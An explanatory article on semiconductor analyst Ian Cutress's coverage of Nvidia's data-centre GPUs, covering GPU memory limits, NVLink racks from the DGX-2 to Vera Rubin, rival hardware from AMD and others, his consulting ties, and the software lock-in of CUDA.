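# Ian Cutress on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and its dominance of AI computing

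## Ian Cutress and his work on Nvidia

Ian Cutress is a semiconductor analyst who writes and broadcasts about how computer chips work and how companies sell them. He spent eleven years at AnandTech, a website known for long technical reviews. Since 2022 he has run his own firm, More Than Moore, which advises chip companies and publishes a newsletter. He also presents the YouTube channel TechTechPotato. He regularly covers Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing.

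He first encountered Nvidia's products as a user. According to his speaker biography from RAISE Summit, a technology conference, he finished a doctorate in computational chemistry at Oxford in 2011 and did the work on the first generation of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The thesis has a long chapter on graphics hardware. Though it predates the AI boom, it is still a good place to learn what a GPU does, because AI companies buy GPUs for the same properties that made them useful to a chemist.

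### What a GPU does

An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, has a few complex cores, each with a lot of circuitry for deciding what to do next and predicting which data it will need. A GPU has very little of this circuitry and far more units for simple arithmetic. Cutress (2011), in *Algorithm Development in Computational Electrochemistry*, described the GPU as "a series of hundreds of computational units with almost zero logic". Video games created the demand for such a chip. To move a car across the screen, the computer must shift every polygon in the car by the same rule, which is faster on a chip that applies one instruction to many values at once.

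Nvidia's chips of that period handled calculations in groups of 32, all performing the same operation on different data. When a group needed a value from memory, it had to wait. By the thesis's rule of thumb, a read from memory took 400 to 600 times as long as an addition. The chip covered the delay by switching to another group whose data had already arrived. If every group was waiting, the arithmetic units stood idle. A program could therefore be "memory bandwidth limited, rather than compute power limited", in Cutress's words, and a chip with more arithmetic units would not have made it any faster.

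The other limit he set out is Amdahl's law, which means that GPUs are worth using only where almost all of the work splits into independent pieces. If a fraction P of a program can run in parallel on N units, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N). A program that is 95% parallel would run at most about 19 times faster on a GPU with 512 units, the number in the best gaming card he listed, and adding more units could never raise the speed-up past 20 times.

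Cutress was simulating how dissolved chemicals drift towards an electrode, which means dividing the liquid into a grid and calculating the concentration at each point, moment by moment. In the method he chose, each point's next value depends only on the present values there and at neighbouring points, so the computer can calculate the whole grid at once. One paper from this research, *Using graphics processors to facilitate explicit digital electrochemical simulation* (2010), reported that a mid-range GPU ran such a simulation five times as fast as a high-end workstation and cost an eighth as much, which works out to forty times as much computation for the same money.

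The thesis also reports a speed-up of up to 4,000 times for a different technique, which follows individual particles. The hardware cannot explain all of that, since by Cutress's figures the best graphics card of 2011 had a peak rate of 1,581 billion operations a second, about twelve times the 130 billion of a top Intel desktop processor. Much of the rest must have come from the improved algorithm, or from the slowness of the older methods he compared it with.

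Cutress was a chemist with a thesis to finish, and he chose Nvidia more for its easier software tools than for its chips. He called CUDA the most developed of the available systems and "arguably the most successful as well". It let researchers write in a high-level language, with ready-made commands for tasks such as copying memory. AMD, the other large maker of graphics cards, and OpenCL, a standard meant to cover both companies' products, offered only low-level programming that required detailed knowledge of the hardware. He acknowledged that AMD's chips were faster at cryptographic hashing, because they could combine three functions in one operation.

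### Neural networks, training and inference

A neural network consists largely of arithmetic that suits a GPU. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and produces a list y, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n

The weights w are the model's parameters. The network then applies a simple function to each result and passes the list on to the next layer. No output in a layer depends on another output in the same layer, so the GPU can calculate thousands of them at the same time. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs requires 100 million multiplications.

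Neural networks also tolerate low-precision arithmetic, which chemistry simulations often cannot. Cutress warned in 2011 that small rounding errors build up over a long simulation, and that the gaming cards of the day ran high-precision arithmetic at an eighth of their normal speed. Hardware for AI has moved towards lower precision. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* (Smith, 2022) gives figures for the H100, a GPU that Nvidia sells for data-centre servers. Its general-purpose units perform about 60 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, while its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together, reach 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

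Companies use these chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this over an enormous body of data, often on thousands of GPUs that must keep exchanging their results. Inference uses the finished model, so the parameters stay fixed and the data passes through in one direction only. Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building* (2025) describes training as a sunk cost and inference as the stage where a model starts to earn money. Operators therefore want each answer to be cheap and quick.

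A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. It produces its answer one token at a time, and in the simplest design the chip must fetch every parameter from memory for each new token. The same memory limit appeared in Cutress's thesis on a much smaller scale.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, which the processor can read at 3 terabytes a second. Reading a model that filled that memory would take about 27 milliseconds, and each token requires one such read, so a single user could receive at most 37 tokens a second. Operators raise the chip's total output by serving many users with each pass through the parameters, though this doesn't make any one answer faster.

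SRAM is memory on the processor itself. It is much faster than off-chip memory but takes up much more room per bit. Nvidia now sells an inference processor, the Groq 3, that relies on SRAM. According to daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*, the chip has a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second but a capacity of only 500 megabytes. That is fifty times the bandwidth and 1/160 of the capacity of the older H100.

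Neither the H100 nor the Groq chip has enough memory to hold a large language model such as GPT-3, Smith's example. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, enough to require five H100s or 700 Groq chips. Large models therefore have to be spread over many processors, and the links between processors then affect speed as much as the processors themselves. Much of Cutress's writing about Nvidia concerns those links.

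### AnandTech and the division of labour

In his farewell article, *From There to Here, and Beyond*, Cutress (2022) recalled that he got into hardware through competitive overclocking, the sport of running processors far beyond their rated speed. An editor he knew from overclocking brought him to AnandTech as a freelancer in 2010. He reviewed motherboards for five years and became Senior CPU Editor. Ryan Smith, who became editor-in-chief after the site's founder left in 2014, handled most of the coverage of graphics processors, including Nvidia's.

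The two men's coverage on 27 March 2018 is an example of this. Nvidia had announced a new switch for connecting GPUs and a server that used it. Smith (2018) explained the switch in *NVIDIA Develops NVLink Switch*, and forty minutes later Cutress (2018) reported on the server, a $399,000 machine with sixteen GPUs, in *NVIDIA's DGX-2*. That August, Cutress live-blogged an Nvidia talk about the same hardware at Hot Chips, an engineering conference. *Hot Chips 2018* (Cutress, 2018) is a minute-by-minute record of what the company's speaker presented, so it is better evidence of Nvidia's claims than of Cutress's opinion of them.

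Cutress wrote little about Nvidia towards the end of his time at AnandTech. Of the last twenty articles that the site lists under his name, from January to March 2022, nine are about Intel, six are about AMD and none is about Nvidia's GPUs. His final day was 18 February. On 22 March, the site published Smith's article on the launch of Hopper, the generation of GPUs that includes the H100. Readers who credit Cutress with AnandTech's Nvidia coverage are often thinking of Smith's work. The site closed in August 2024. In a farewell reproduced in TidBITS's *AnandTech Ceases Publication, Maintains Archives and Forums* (2024), Smith blamed the closure on a shrinking market for written technology journalism.

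### The newsletter, videos and podcasts

Authorship is also sometimes unclear in Cutress's own newsletter, More Than Moore, because Smith now writes there too. Its front page from June 2025 shows two reports on Nvidia's quarterly results. The February report, subtitled "It prints money!", has only Smith's name. The May report has both names, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote a given line, so its judgements belong to both. In March 2025 the newsletter also ran a guest post about GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Lockwood (2025), a supercomputing specialist, gave impressions already published elsewhere. The newsletter's archive shows that it had covered a question-and-answer session with Jensen Huang a year earlier. According to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026), Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive on 12 November 2026.

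Two later posts matter more for his own views. In *Ho Ho Ho, Groq+NVIDIA Is A Gift*, written late on Christmas Eve 2025, Cutress (2025) reacted to Nvidia's $20 billion deal for the technology and staff of Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips. He called the post a short stub with his "initial takes", and it is best read that way. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, his account of the 2026 conference, covers the first products from that deal and Nvidia's plans for later generations.

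He also discusses AI chips in videos and podcasts. He co-hosts The AI Hardware Show, a regular programme on new AI chips. A TechTechPotato video of 19 December 2025, which LunarCrush lists, surveys data-centre chips for training. It compares the plans of Nvidia and AMD with the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and with those of the Chinese companies Huawei and Biren. Just before GTC in March 2025, he was the guest on the hundredth episode of insideHPC's *@HPCpodcast*, where he talked about the GPU market and what he expected from the conference. Spoken remarks are looser than written analysis, so the exact wording of a forecast he makes in conversation deserves less weight.

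### Who pays him

Cutress sells advice to the industry he comments on. His biography for the 2025 RAISE Summit lists Intel, AMD, IBM, Qualcomm, Tenstorrent and Ayar Labs as current clients of his firm, More Than Moore. It also lists TSMC, Applied Materials, Lattice, Supermicro, Facebook, MediaTek and Baidu as companies the firm has made content for. Nvidia is on neither list, but a speaker's biography is not a formal disclosure, so Nvidia may still have paid him at some point.

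Among the clients, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent compete directly with Nvidia in selling AI processors, and they gain if customers come to believe that its lead is fragile. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, and Supermicro, which builds servers around them, are also on the lists, and both do well when Nvidia does. Cutress also consults for institutional investors on the technical details of new processors. The biography does not name these investors, who could profit from either a rise or a fall in Nvidia's shares.

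These interests do not make his technical statements wrong, and anyone can check a bandwidth figure or the number of chips in a server against the manufacturer's specifications. The interests matter more for judgements that nobody can check yet, such as whether a rival's chip will sell. His praise of Nvidia is more credible because Nvidia competes with the companies known to pay him. His optimism about AMD or Tenstorrent needs support from someone who does not work for them.

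Access to companies can influence an analyst less obviously than money does. In his AnandTech farewell, Cutress described persuading AMD to offer a better price for one of its processors the evening before launch as a "crowning moment". The same article mentions "continued consulting", which suggests that he was already advising companies while he was still a journalist. His relations with Nvidia look more distant. His biography lists interviews with executives including Lisa Su of AMD, Jim Keller of Tenstorrent and Andrew Feldman of the AI chip company Cerebras, but nobody from Nvidia. A reader's comment under his report on the 2026 conference quotes him as saying that he had not received a press or analyst pass that year, although the report itself describes him as "on the ground". An analyst in that position hears less from the company's engineers in private, but also has less to lose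 by annoying them.

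## Nvidia's hardware, from single chips to whole racks

Since 2018 Nvidia has made its AI hardware faster both by improving the GPU and by linking more GPUs to share one job. Cutress wrote about the start of this period, when Nvidia's largest server held sixteen GPUs, and about the Rubin generation of 2026, which comes in racks of 72. He does not seem to have published a written assessment of the hardware in between (the H100, the H200 and Blackwell), so the judgements on those chips come from other analysts.

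### The DGX-2

In March 2018, Cutress reported on the DGX-2, a server with sixteen GPUs. It had twice as many GPUs as its predecessor, the DGX-1, and they were the same type, so its peak arithmetic speed also doubled. According to Cutress's comparison, power consumption nearly tripled, from 3.5 to 10 kilowatts. The price rose from $149,000 to $399,000, or from about $19,000 to about $25,000 per GPU. Cutress wrote that Nvidia was "making money hand-over-fist" and that its customers were willing to pay.

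Besides more memory and storage, the money bought a better way to connect GPUs. Each GPU in the DGX-2 had six NVLink connections with a combined bandwidth of 300 gigabytes a second. If a GPU has to divide its links among all the others, each pair gets only 1/(n − 1) of the bandwidth, where n is the number of GPUs, according to Cutress's notes on Nvidia's Hot Chips talk that August. For sixteen GPUs, that is 20 gigabytes a second. Nvidia solved this with the NVSwitch, a chip that passes data between GPUs. Each GPU connects all its links to the switches and can use its full bandwidth to reach any other GPU, even while the rest are communicating.

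The switches also let each GPU read the memory of the other fifteen, creating a shared pool of 512 gigabytes. Cutress's notes from the talk include the phrase "one gigantic GPU". He had been more careful in his own March article, writing that the pooling came "with the usual tradeoffs involved if going off-chip". A GPU still reads its own memory much faster than another's, so programmers have to think about where they put their data.

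Cutress reported Nvidia's claim that the DGX-2 could train a translation model ten times as fast as the DGX-1, in under two days instead of fifteen. Nvidia's own later figures suggest that the new connections account for only part of that gain. Nvidia's *NVSwitch* compares the DGX-2 with two DGX-1s, which also have sixteen GPUs between them, and finds it 2.7 times as fast at training a neural network and 2.4 times as fast at a weather simulation. Two DGX-1s are at most about twice as fast as one, so on a similar task the DGX-2 should be at most about 5.4 times as fast as a single DGX-1. The rest of the tenfold gain must have come from something else, such as the larger memory on each GPU or newer software.

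Cutress noted at Hot Chips that customers could not buy the switches separately. They had to buy either a DGX-2 or a set of Nvidia's GPU boards that they could design the rest of the server around.

### Hopper and the memory limit

The H100, the main GPU of the Hopper generation, introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Earlier Nvidia GPUs could calculate with 8-bit whole numbers, but floating-point numbers cover a wider range of values. TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* reports that the new format doubles the chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. It also halves the data the chip has to move. Smith thought that Hopper's biggest gains came from avoiding work in this way. However, the H100 uses up to 700 watts, compared with 400 for its predecessor, the A100. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, judged that the improvement in performance relative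 to total cost of ownership was poor, because Nvidia had raised the price so much.

Lower precision helps most where memory is the bottleneck. In his More Than Moore report on the 2026 conference, Cutress divides inference into two stages. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is the main limit. In "decode", it produces the answer token by token, and memory bandwidth is the limit.

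A model with 70 billion parameters shows how strict the second limit is. At one byte per parameter it takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits in the H100's 80. (Groq's first chip, which had only SRAM, needed ten racks for a model of this size, by Cutress's estimate.) To produce a token for a single user, the GPU has to read all 70 gigabytes, so

greatest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

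The H100 that Nvidia eventually sold reads 3.35 terabytes a second, a little more than the company announced at launch. Dividing that rate by 70 gigabytes gives about 48 tokens a second. The formula does not include the chip's arithmetic speed.

The H200 is a direct test of this, because Nvidia kept the H100's processor and changed only the memory. According to The Next Platform, a website about large-scale computing, the H200 has 1.76 times the memory capacity and 1.43 times the bandwidth at the same 700 watts. That comes to 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second, and the higher bandwidth raises the limit for the 70-billion-parameter model to about 69 tokens a second. The extra capacity also lets the H200 serve more people at once, because the GPU has to store intermediate results from each user's conversation. After loading the model, an H200 has 71 gigabytes left for these results, compared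 with 10 on an H100.

Measured results agree with the arithmetic. The Decoder's *AI inference benchmark* reports that the H200 was up to 1.5 times as fast as the H100 in MLPerf, a set of tests in which chip companies submit results under common rules. The H100's memory had evidently been holding back its processor. The Next Platform called it "alarming" that the high cost of HBM was limiting performance across the industry. It also noted that AMD's competing MI300X would have 192 gigabytes of memory and 5.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, both more than the H200.

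### Blackwell and the 72-GPU rack

Chip factories print circuits through a mask, and the equipment limits how large a single die (one piece of silicon) can be. The H100 was already close to that limit. For Blackwell, the next generation, Nvidia put two maximum-size dies in one package. According to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, a connection of 10 terabytes a second joins them so that software sees a single GPU. Each die has half of the memory, and that half supplies 4 terabytes a second. Even if the 10 terabytes counts traffic in both directions, either die can read the other's half at full speed, which was not possible in the "gigantic GPU" of 2018.

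Blackwell also introduced 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which in Nvidia's format lie between −6 and +6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains how Nvidia makes such crude numbers usable. Every group of sixteen shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole table of numbers has another, so a group of very small parameters can use the full range, as a group of large ones can. With the scale factors, each number takes 4.5 bits, and the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 39 gigabytes. In Nvidia's internal tests, results were generally within 1% of those from 8-bit arithmetic, though a customer with an unusual model would want to check that.

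According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (2024), the B200 GPU has 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 2.4 times as much as the H100. The smaller numbers allow another factor of 1.8, so the B200 should produce about 4.2 times as many tokens. The Decoder reports up to four times as many in MLPerf, on a model with 70 billion parameters. The gain per die is about half that. The B200 also draws more power, 1,000 watts compared with 700, so its output per watt is a little under three times the H100's.

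Nvidia sells most of these GPUs in the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The Next Platform described the rack as the new unit of performance, replacing the eight-GPU server. Linking GPUs can make a model respond faster to each user. If eight H100s share the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, each stores an eighth of every layer. Together they can read the model eight times as fast, which raises the limit for one user from 48 to about 380 tokens a second. But no GPU can start on the next layer until it has the others' results from the current one. The GPUs must exchange results in each of a large model's dozens of layers for every token, so slow links would cancel much of the gain.

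Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many smaller networks (the experts), and the model selects a few of them for each token. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs, and since the selection isn't known in advance, any GPU may have to send data to any other. That traffic uses NVLink within a server, but between servers it has to use an ordinary network, which is much slower. The NVL72 connects all 72 of its GPUs with NVLink.

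Nvidia's figure for NVLink is 1.8 terabytes a second for each Blackwell GPU, but this adds the two directions together, according to SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that Patel runs. Data travels each way at 900 gigabytes a second, about a ninth of the speed at which the GPU reads its own memory, so Cutress's caveat about going off-chip also applies to the rack.

### The thirtyfold claim

Nvidia's best-known claim for the NVL72 is that it runs inference 30 times as fast as Hopper. The company has used this number for two comparisons. In the MLPerf results of April 2025, it compared the rack with a server of eight H200s. The rack had nine times as many GPUs, so each was about 3.3 times as fast, which is close to the gain expected from the memory figures. When Nvidia announced the rack in March 2024, however, it projected a thirtyfold gain over the same number of H100s for a mixture-of-experts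 model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Within weeks, Patel and Nishball were asking whether this was true.

It was optimistic, but a gain well above 3.3 is possible for models of that kind. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one GPU and gains little from the other 71. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, benefits much more from the fast links. On this model the NVL72 was 15 times as fast as the H200 in InferenceMAX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that measures output per GPU. Nvidia reported this figure itself, so it is probably the most favourable point on the curve. Nvidia also says that better software cut the cost of running another model from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months, on the same hardware. Blackwell's advantage over Hopper therefore depends on the model, the date and how quickly each user needs an answer.

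### Vera Rubin

The current generation is Vera Rubin, named after the astronomer. Vera is the CPU and Rubin the GPU. The rack again has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia says it is in full production. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July 2026 that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) lists 336 billion transistors for the GPU, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion, and 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth. The largest change is in the memory, which Lockwood lists at 288 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second.

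| GPU | HBM capacity (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, both directions (TB/s) | Most tokens per second for one user (70 GB model, one GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 48 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 69 |
| B200 | 192 | 8 | 1.8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 288 | 22 | 3.6 | 314 |

Cutress called Rubin a "happy mix" that offers "incredible compute and incredible memory bandwidth", and so suits both stages of inference. (His report attributes the 22 terabytes to Rubin Ultra, a later version, but the figure belongs to Rubin itself.) He thought, however, that Rubin alone would not reach the 800 to 1,000 tokens a second that some customers will pay extra for, which is why Nvidia offers racks of Groq chips to go with it.

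Nvidia's product names don't reliably indicate size. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that the company would call this rack the NVL144, because it had decided to count each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. It has since gone back to NVL72. The roadmap that Cutress reported in 2026 includes the NVL1152, a version of a later rack called Kyber. If Nvidia is still counting packages, the NVL1152 would have 1,152 linked GPUs, sixteen times as many as today's rack.

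### Selling racks instead of chips

Smith and Cutress gave their More Than Moore post on Nvidia's results of May 2025 the subtitle "China Headwind, Networking Tailwind". Blanchard and Newman (2025) report in *NVIDIA Q1 FY 2026 Revenue Jumps 69% Despite China Export Setback* that networking revenue rose 64% in one quarter to $5 billion, with NVLink products contributing more than $1 billion. Networking was still only about 13% of the $39.1 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in. A stronger sign that the company had moved to selling systems is its sales of the GB200, the combination of CPU and GPUs that goes into the racks. Jander (2025) reports in *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* that about 70% of data-centre sales came from Blackwell, and specifically from the GB200.

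These sales do not prove that customers preferred racks, because Nvidia had limited the alternatives. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Nvidia's manufacturer could not supply enough Blackwell chips, so Nvidia directed almost all of them to rack-scale systems and effectively cancelled most of the eight-GPU versions. Demand has held up since then, though. In May 2026, The Market Online put Nvidia's annualised networking revenue at nearly $60 billion, about three times the level of a year earlier. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reported that quarterly data-centre revenue was $89 billion and that supply was still limiting growth.

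On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a Hopper chip with reduced performance that the company had designed for China under earlier restrictions. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule came in, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). Converge Digest also reports $2.5 billion of chips that Nvidia could not ship and an expected loss of $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Total revenue in the quarter when the rule came in still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

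### What the racks cost their owners

Air cooling, partly from ten fans, was enough for the 10-kilowatt DGX-2, but an NVL72 needs liquid cooling. The standard copper bar that distributes power in a rack could carry about 35 kilowatts, and Nvidia needed roughly four times that, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*. The company had to design a thicker bar and a deeper cabinet. Many existing data centres cannot supply 140 kilowatts to one cabinet, or remove the heat, without rebuilding.

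Nvidia packs the GPUs so tightly because its NVLink cables are copper, which carries fast signals only over short distances. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, explains that fitting more GPUs within the cables' reach produces more tokens per kilowatt. Nvidia was planning 600-kilowatt racks for 2027 for the same reason. Optical links would work over longer distances, and Cutress reported in 2026 that Nvidia was designing copper and optical versions side by side.

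Electricity is a fairly small expense. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, estimates that a gigawatt of GPUs uses about $850 million worth a year. He worries more about depreciation, citing an analysis in which a GPU's computing time loses 70 to 80% of its value in two years. An owner therefore has to earn the money back quickly, which depends on what people will pay for the output. One of Cutress's main complaints about the industry in 2026 concerned the value of that output. He wrote that there is "no point making tokens if they're not worth anything", and wished that chief executives would talk about the value of tokens as well as the number.

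Buying the whole rack from one company also weakens the customer's position. According to Gradient Flow's *NVIDIA's Next Moves* (2026), the parts work better together, but buyers have fewer alternatives to keep prices in check. SemiAnalysis found that Vera Rubin gives the large cloud companies much less freedom to customise the system than before.

### Rival racks

AMD's competing rack, Helios, also has 72 GPUs. Smith alone wrote the article on Helios that Cutress's newsletter ran in June 2025. On paper, Helios is now very close to Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* lists 31 terabytes of HBM, against about 21 for Vera Rubin, and 23.3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth per GPU, against 22. The links between its GPUs carry 260 terabytes a second in total, almost the same as Nvidia's. The links use an open standard over Ethernet, so customers should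 eventually be able to buy parts from several suppliers.

AMD (2026) also claims 15% more peak 4-bit performance than "the leading competitive solution". Helios is rated at 2.9 exaflops (billion billion operations a second), which implies about 2.5 exaflops for the rival, or 35 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) for each of 72 GPUs. Lockwood's page on Rubin lists both 35 and 50 petaflops, and Nvidia advertises the higher figure for inference. At 50 petaflops per GPU, Vera Rubin reaches 3.6 exaflops and Helios is about a fifth slower. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar, but that depends on prices and software, which are harder for outsiders to check than memory sizes.

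Other companies have linked large numbers of chips with their own designs. Google connected its own AI chips in groups of thousands before the NVL72 existed, although each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix system uses optical cables to join 384 processors, each weaker than Nvidia's.

AMD's remaining disadvantage is Nvidia's head start. Nvidia was already earning most of its data-centre revenue from Blackwell in early 2025, and its customers have had more than a year to learn how to run 72-GPU racks. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* names Microsoft Azure and OpenAI as Helios customers, but the deployments it describes are planned. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were already running at four cloud companies by July 2026.

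## CUDA, rival chips and how long Nvidia's lead may last

The specifications of AMD's Helios rack nearly match those of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, yet in August 2026 Nvidia could still sell more hardware than it could make. The usual explanation is CUDA. The argument is that AI code depends on CUDA's libraries, moving that code to another chip is expensive, competitors' software is worse, and Nvidia has reserved so much manufacturing capacity that even a rival with good software would struggle to deliver. If all four claims are true, Nvidia can keep its customers even when a rival has an equally good chip.

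Cutress does not seem to have made this argument in full. He discussed Nvidia, AMD and Intel on the @HPCpodcast in March 2025, but insideHPC's summary of the episode lists his topics, not his conclusions. His most useful material on software comes from an interview with two people who were building a competing chip.

### Why AI code depends on CUDA

CUDA grew out of a student project. According to Slashdot's *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, which summarises a Wired article of May 2026, Ian Buck wrote Brook, a language for general calculations on gaming chips, as a doctoral student at Stanford. Nvidia hired him, and he and John Nickolls led the development of CUDA.

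Modular (2025), a start-up whose software competes with CUDA, credits much of CUDA's success to Nvidia's decision to build a single line of GPUs, from gaming cards to data-centre processors, and accept that some would cost more or use more power than specialised designs. Programmers could learn CUDA on a card they already owned and later run the same code on a much bigger machine. As more programmers did this, they wrote more libraries, which attracted others. Cutress, a chemist who chose Nvidia for its tools, was an early example.

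Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves, but this only partly frees them from Nvidia. Most use PyTorch, a framework in which a layer of a neural network takes a line or two of code. PyTorch selects the code that runs on the chip, so in principle developers could change the chip and keep the program. On an Nvidia GPU, however, PyTorch still uses Nvidia's own libraries for much of the arithmetic, and any other chip needs replacements that are just as fast. In January 2023 SemiAnalysis argued that PyTorch 2.0 and Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU code, were already disrupting Nvidia's position. Nearly four years later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue is about twice what it was a year before.

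### What it takes to move a model

The replacements start with kernels, small programs that run on the chip and each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Jim Keller, a chip designer known for his work at AMD, Apple and Tesla, had recently joined Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI processors, when he spoke to Cutress (2021) in *An Interview with Tenstorrent*. Keller explained that PyTorch produces a graph of the model's operations, a compiler splits the graph into pieces that can run in parallel, and each piece runs its kernels.

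A kernel can give the right answer and still be very slow. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications, though the matrices contain only 2N² numbers. The chip's fastest memory is too small for whole matrices, so the kernel works through them in square blocks. For each pair of blocks with side b, it loads 2b² numbers and does b³ multiplications:

multiplications per number loaded = b³ / 2b² = b/2

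Increasing the side of each block from 32 to 128 raises the number of multiplications the chip does for each number it fetches from 16 to 64, so it spends less time waiting for memory. Larger blocks help until they no longer fit in on-chip memory, and the largest size that fits differs from chip to chip. A kernel tuned for an H100 may therefore run on another processor at a fraction of that processor's potential speed.

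A large model also has to run on many chips. AI software companies had told Cutress that going from one chip to several means splitting the graph across them. In the same interview, Keller listed the separate layers GPU programmers have to deal with: the individual thread, the group of arithmetic units that runs it, the whole chip, NVLink, and finally the ordinary network. Nvidia's libraries handle much of this, and a customer who leaves has to replace them too. The engineers then have to test everything. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a small discrepancy may be harmless or a bug.

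Some of the lock-in comes from the hardware. Ljubisa Bajic, then Tenstorrent's chief executive, gave Cutress the example of a feature that lets Nvidia's GPUs run up to twice as fast if the data meets certain constraints. A developer who trains a model to use that feature loses the speedup on a chip without it.

Tenstorrent's answer was to make data move between chips the same way it moves within one, so that the same software would cover both. When Cutress asked whether programmers would still have to allow for the slower links between chips, Keller said the compiler would handle that. Bajic put the software at about 50,000 lines of code, compared with millions for a less tidy design. He also conceded that each customer would need integration work and that Tenstorrent would eventually need an ecosystem of outside developers, which Nvidia already has. In the short term, Keller wanted 100 programmers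 using the hardware every day. Keller and Bajic had a product to sell, so their account of what makes porting hard is more reliable than their claim to have solved it. Tenstorrent was also a client of Cutress's firm by 2025.

Keller has since become blunter. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller criticizes Nvidia's CUDA, x86* quotes a post on X in which he called CUDA "a swamp, not a moat", built by piling one thing on another. He said the same of x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors. But x86 kept its customers for decades, so a platform built this way can still be hard to displace.

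Keller thinks Nvidia itself may have made it easier to leave CUDA. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Might End the 'CUDA Moat' With Its Latest Update*, describes CUDA Tile, which lets programmers write operations on whole blocks of numbers and leaves the compiler to choose the details. Triton works in a similar way, so Keller expects developers to be able to translate CUDA Tile code into Triton and run it on AMD's chips. Zuhair disagrees, because the layer underneath CUDA Tile is proprietary and Nvidia has optimised it for its own hardware. They may both be right, since the code becomes easier to move but its speed still depends on the quality of the other company's compiler.

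### Competitors' software

The Wired article argues that AMD and Intel offer chips with competitive specifications but that bugs, poor compatibility and weak adoption have held back their software. Keller told Cutress that he had seen many start-ups finish a chip and only then plan to hire 300 people to make it work, which to him meant that "they don't really have a plan". The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that Amazon's own documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to the adoption of the company's in-house AI chips.

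These problems matter less for inference, because the chips don't have to combine corrections to the parameters as they do in training. A company that serves a few models to millions of people can also afford to tune each one by hand. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip start-up, told the site that for inference CUDA "is no longer a factor". Rebellions sells inference chips, so he has an interest in saying this, and Nvidia says that developers rely on its libraries more every year. But the economics support a weaker claim, that CUDA probably has less hold on big companies running a few models in huge volumes than on organisations with many smaller programs and few engineers to rewrite them.

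### Whether coding agents change the cost

AI agents can now write much of this low-level software. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, said his team used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. Such work used to take specialist teams years, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek's founder has also said that coding agents and the company's own programming language made it much easier to build AI software.

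Ten hours for a software layer is remarkable, but customers also have millions of lines of their own code written around CUDA. Nixon's figure also doesn't measure how fast the new software runs, which is what a buyer would pay for. Chris Lattner, the founder of Modular, calls the excitement "very overblown" because the hard part is tuning code for production, and agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from. He has a commercial reason to be doubtful, since Modular sells software that runs on many kinds of chip and cheap agents could do some of the same work. Bing Xu, who sold his last chip-software start-up to Nvidia, says that verification is now the main bottleneck.

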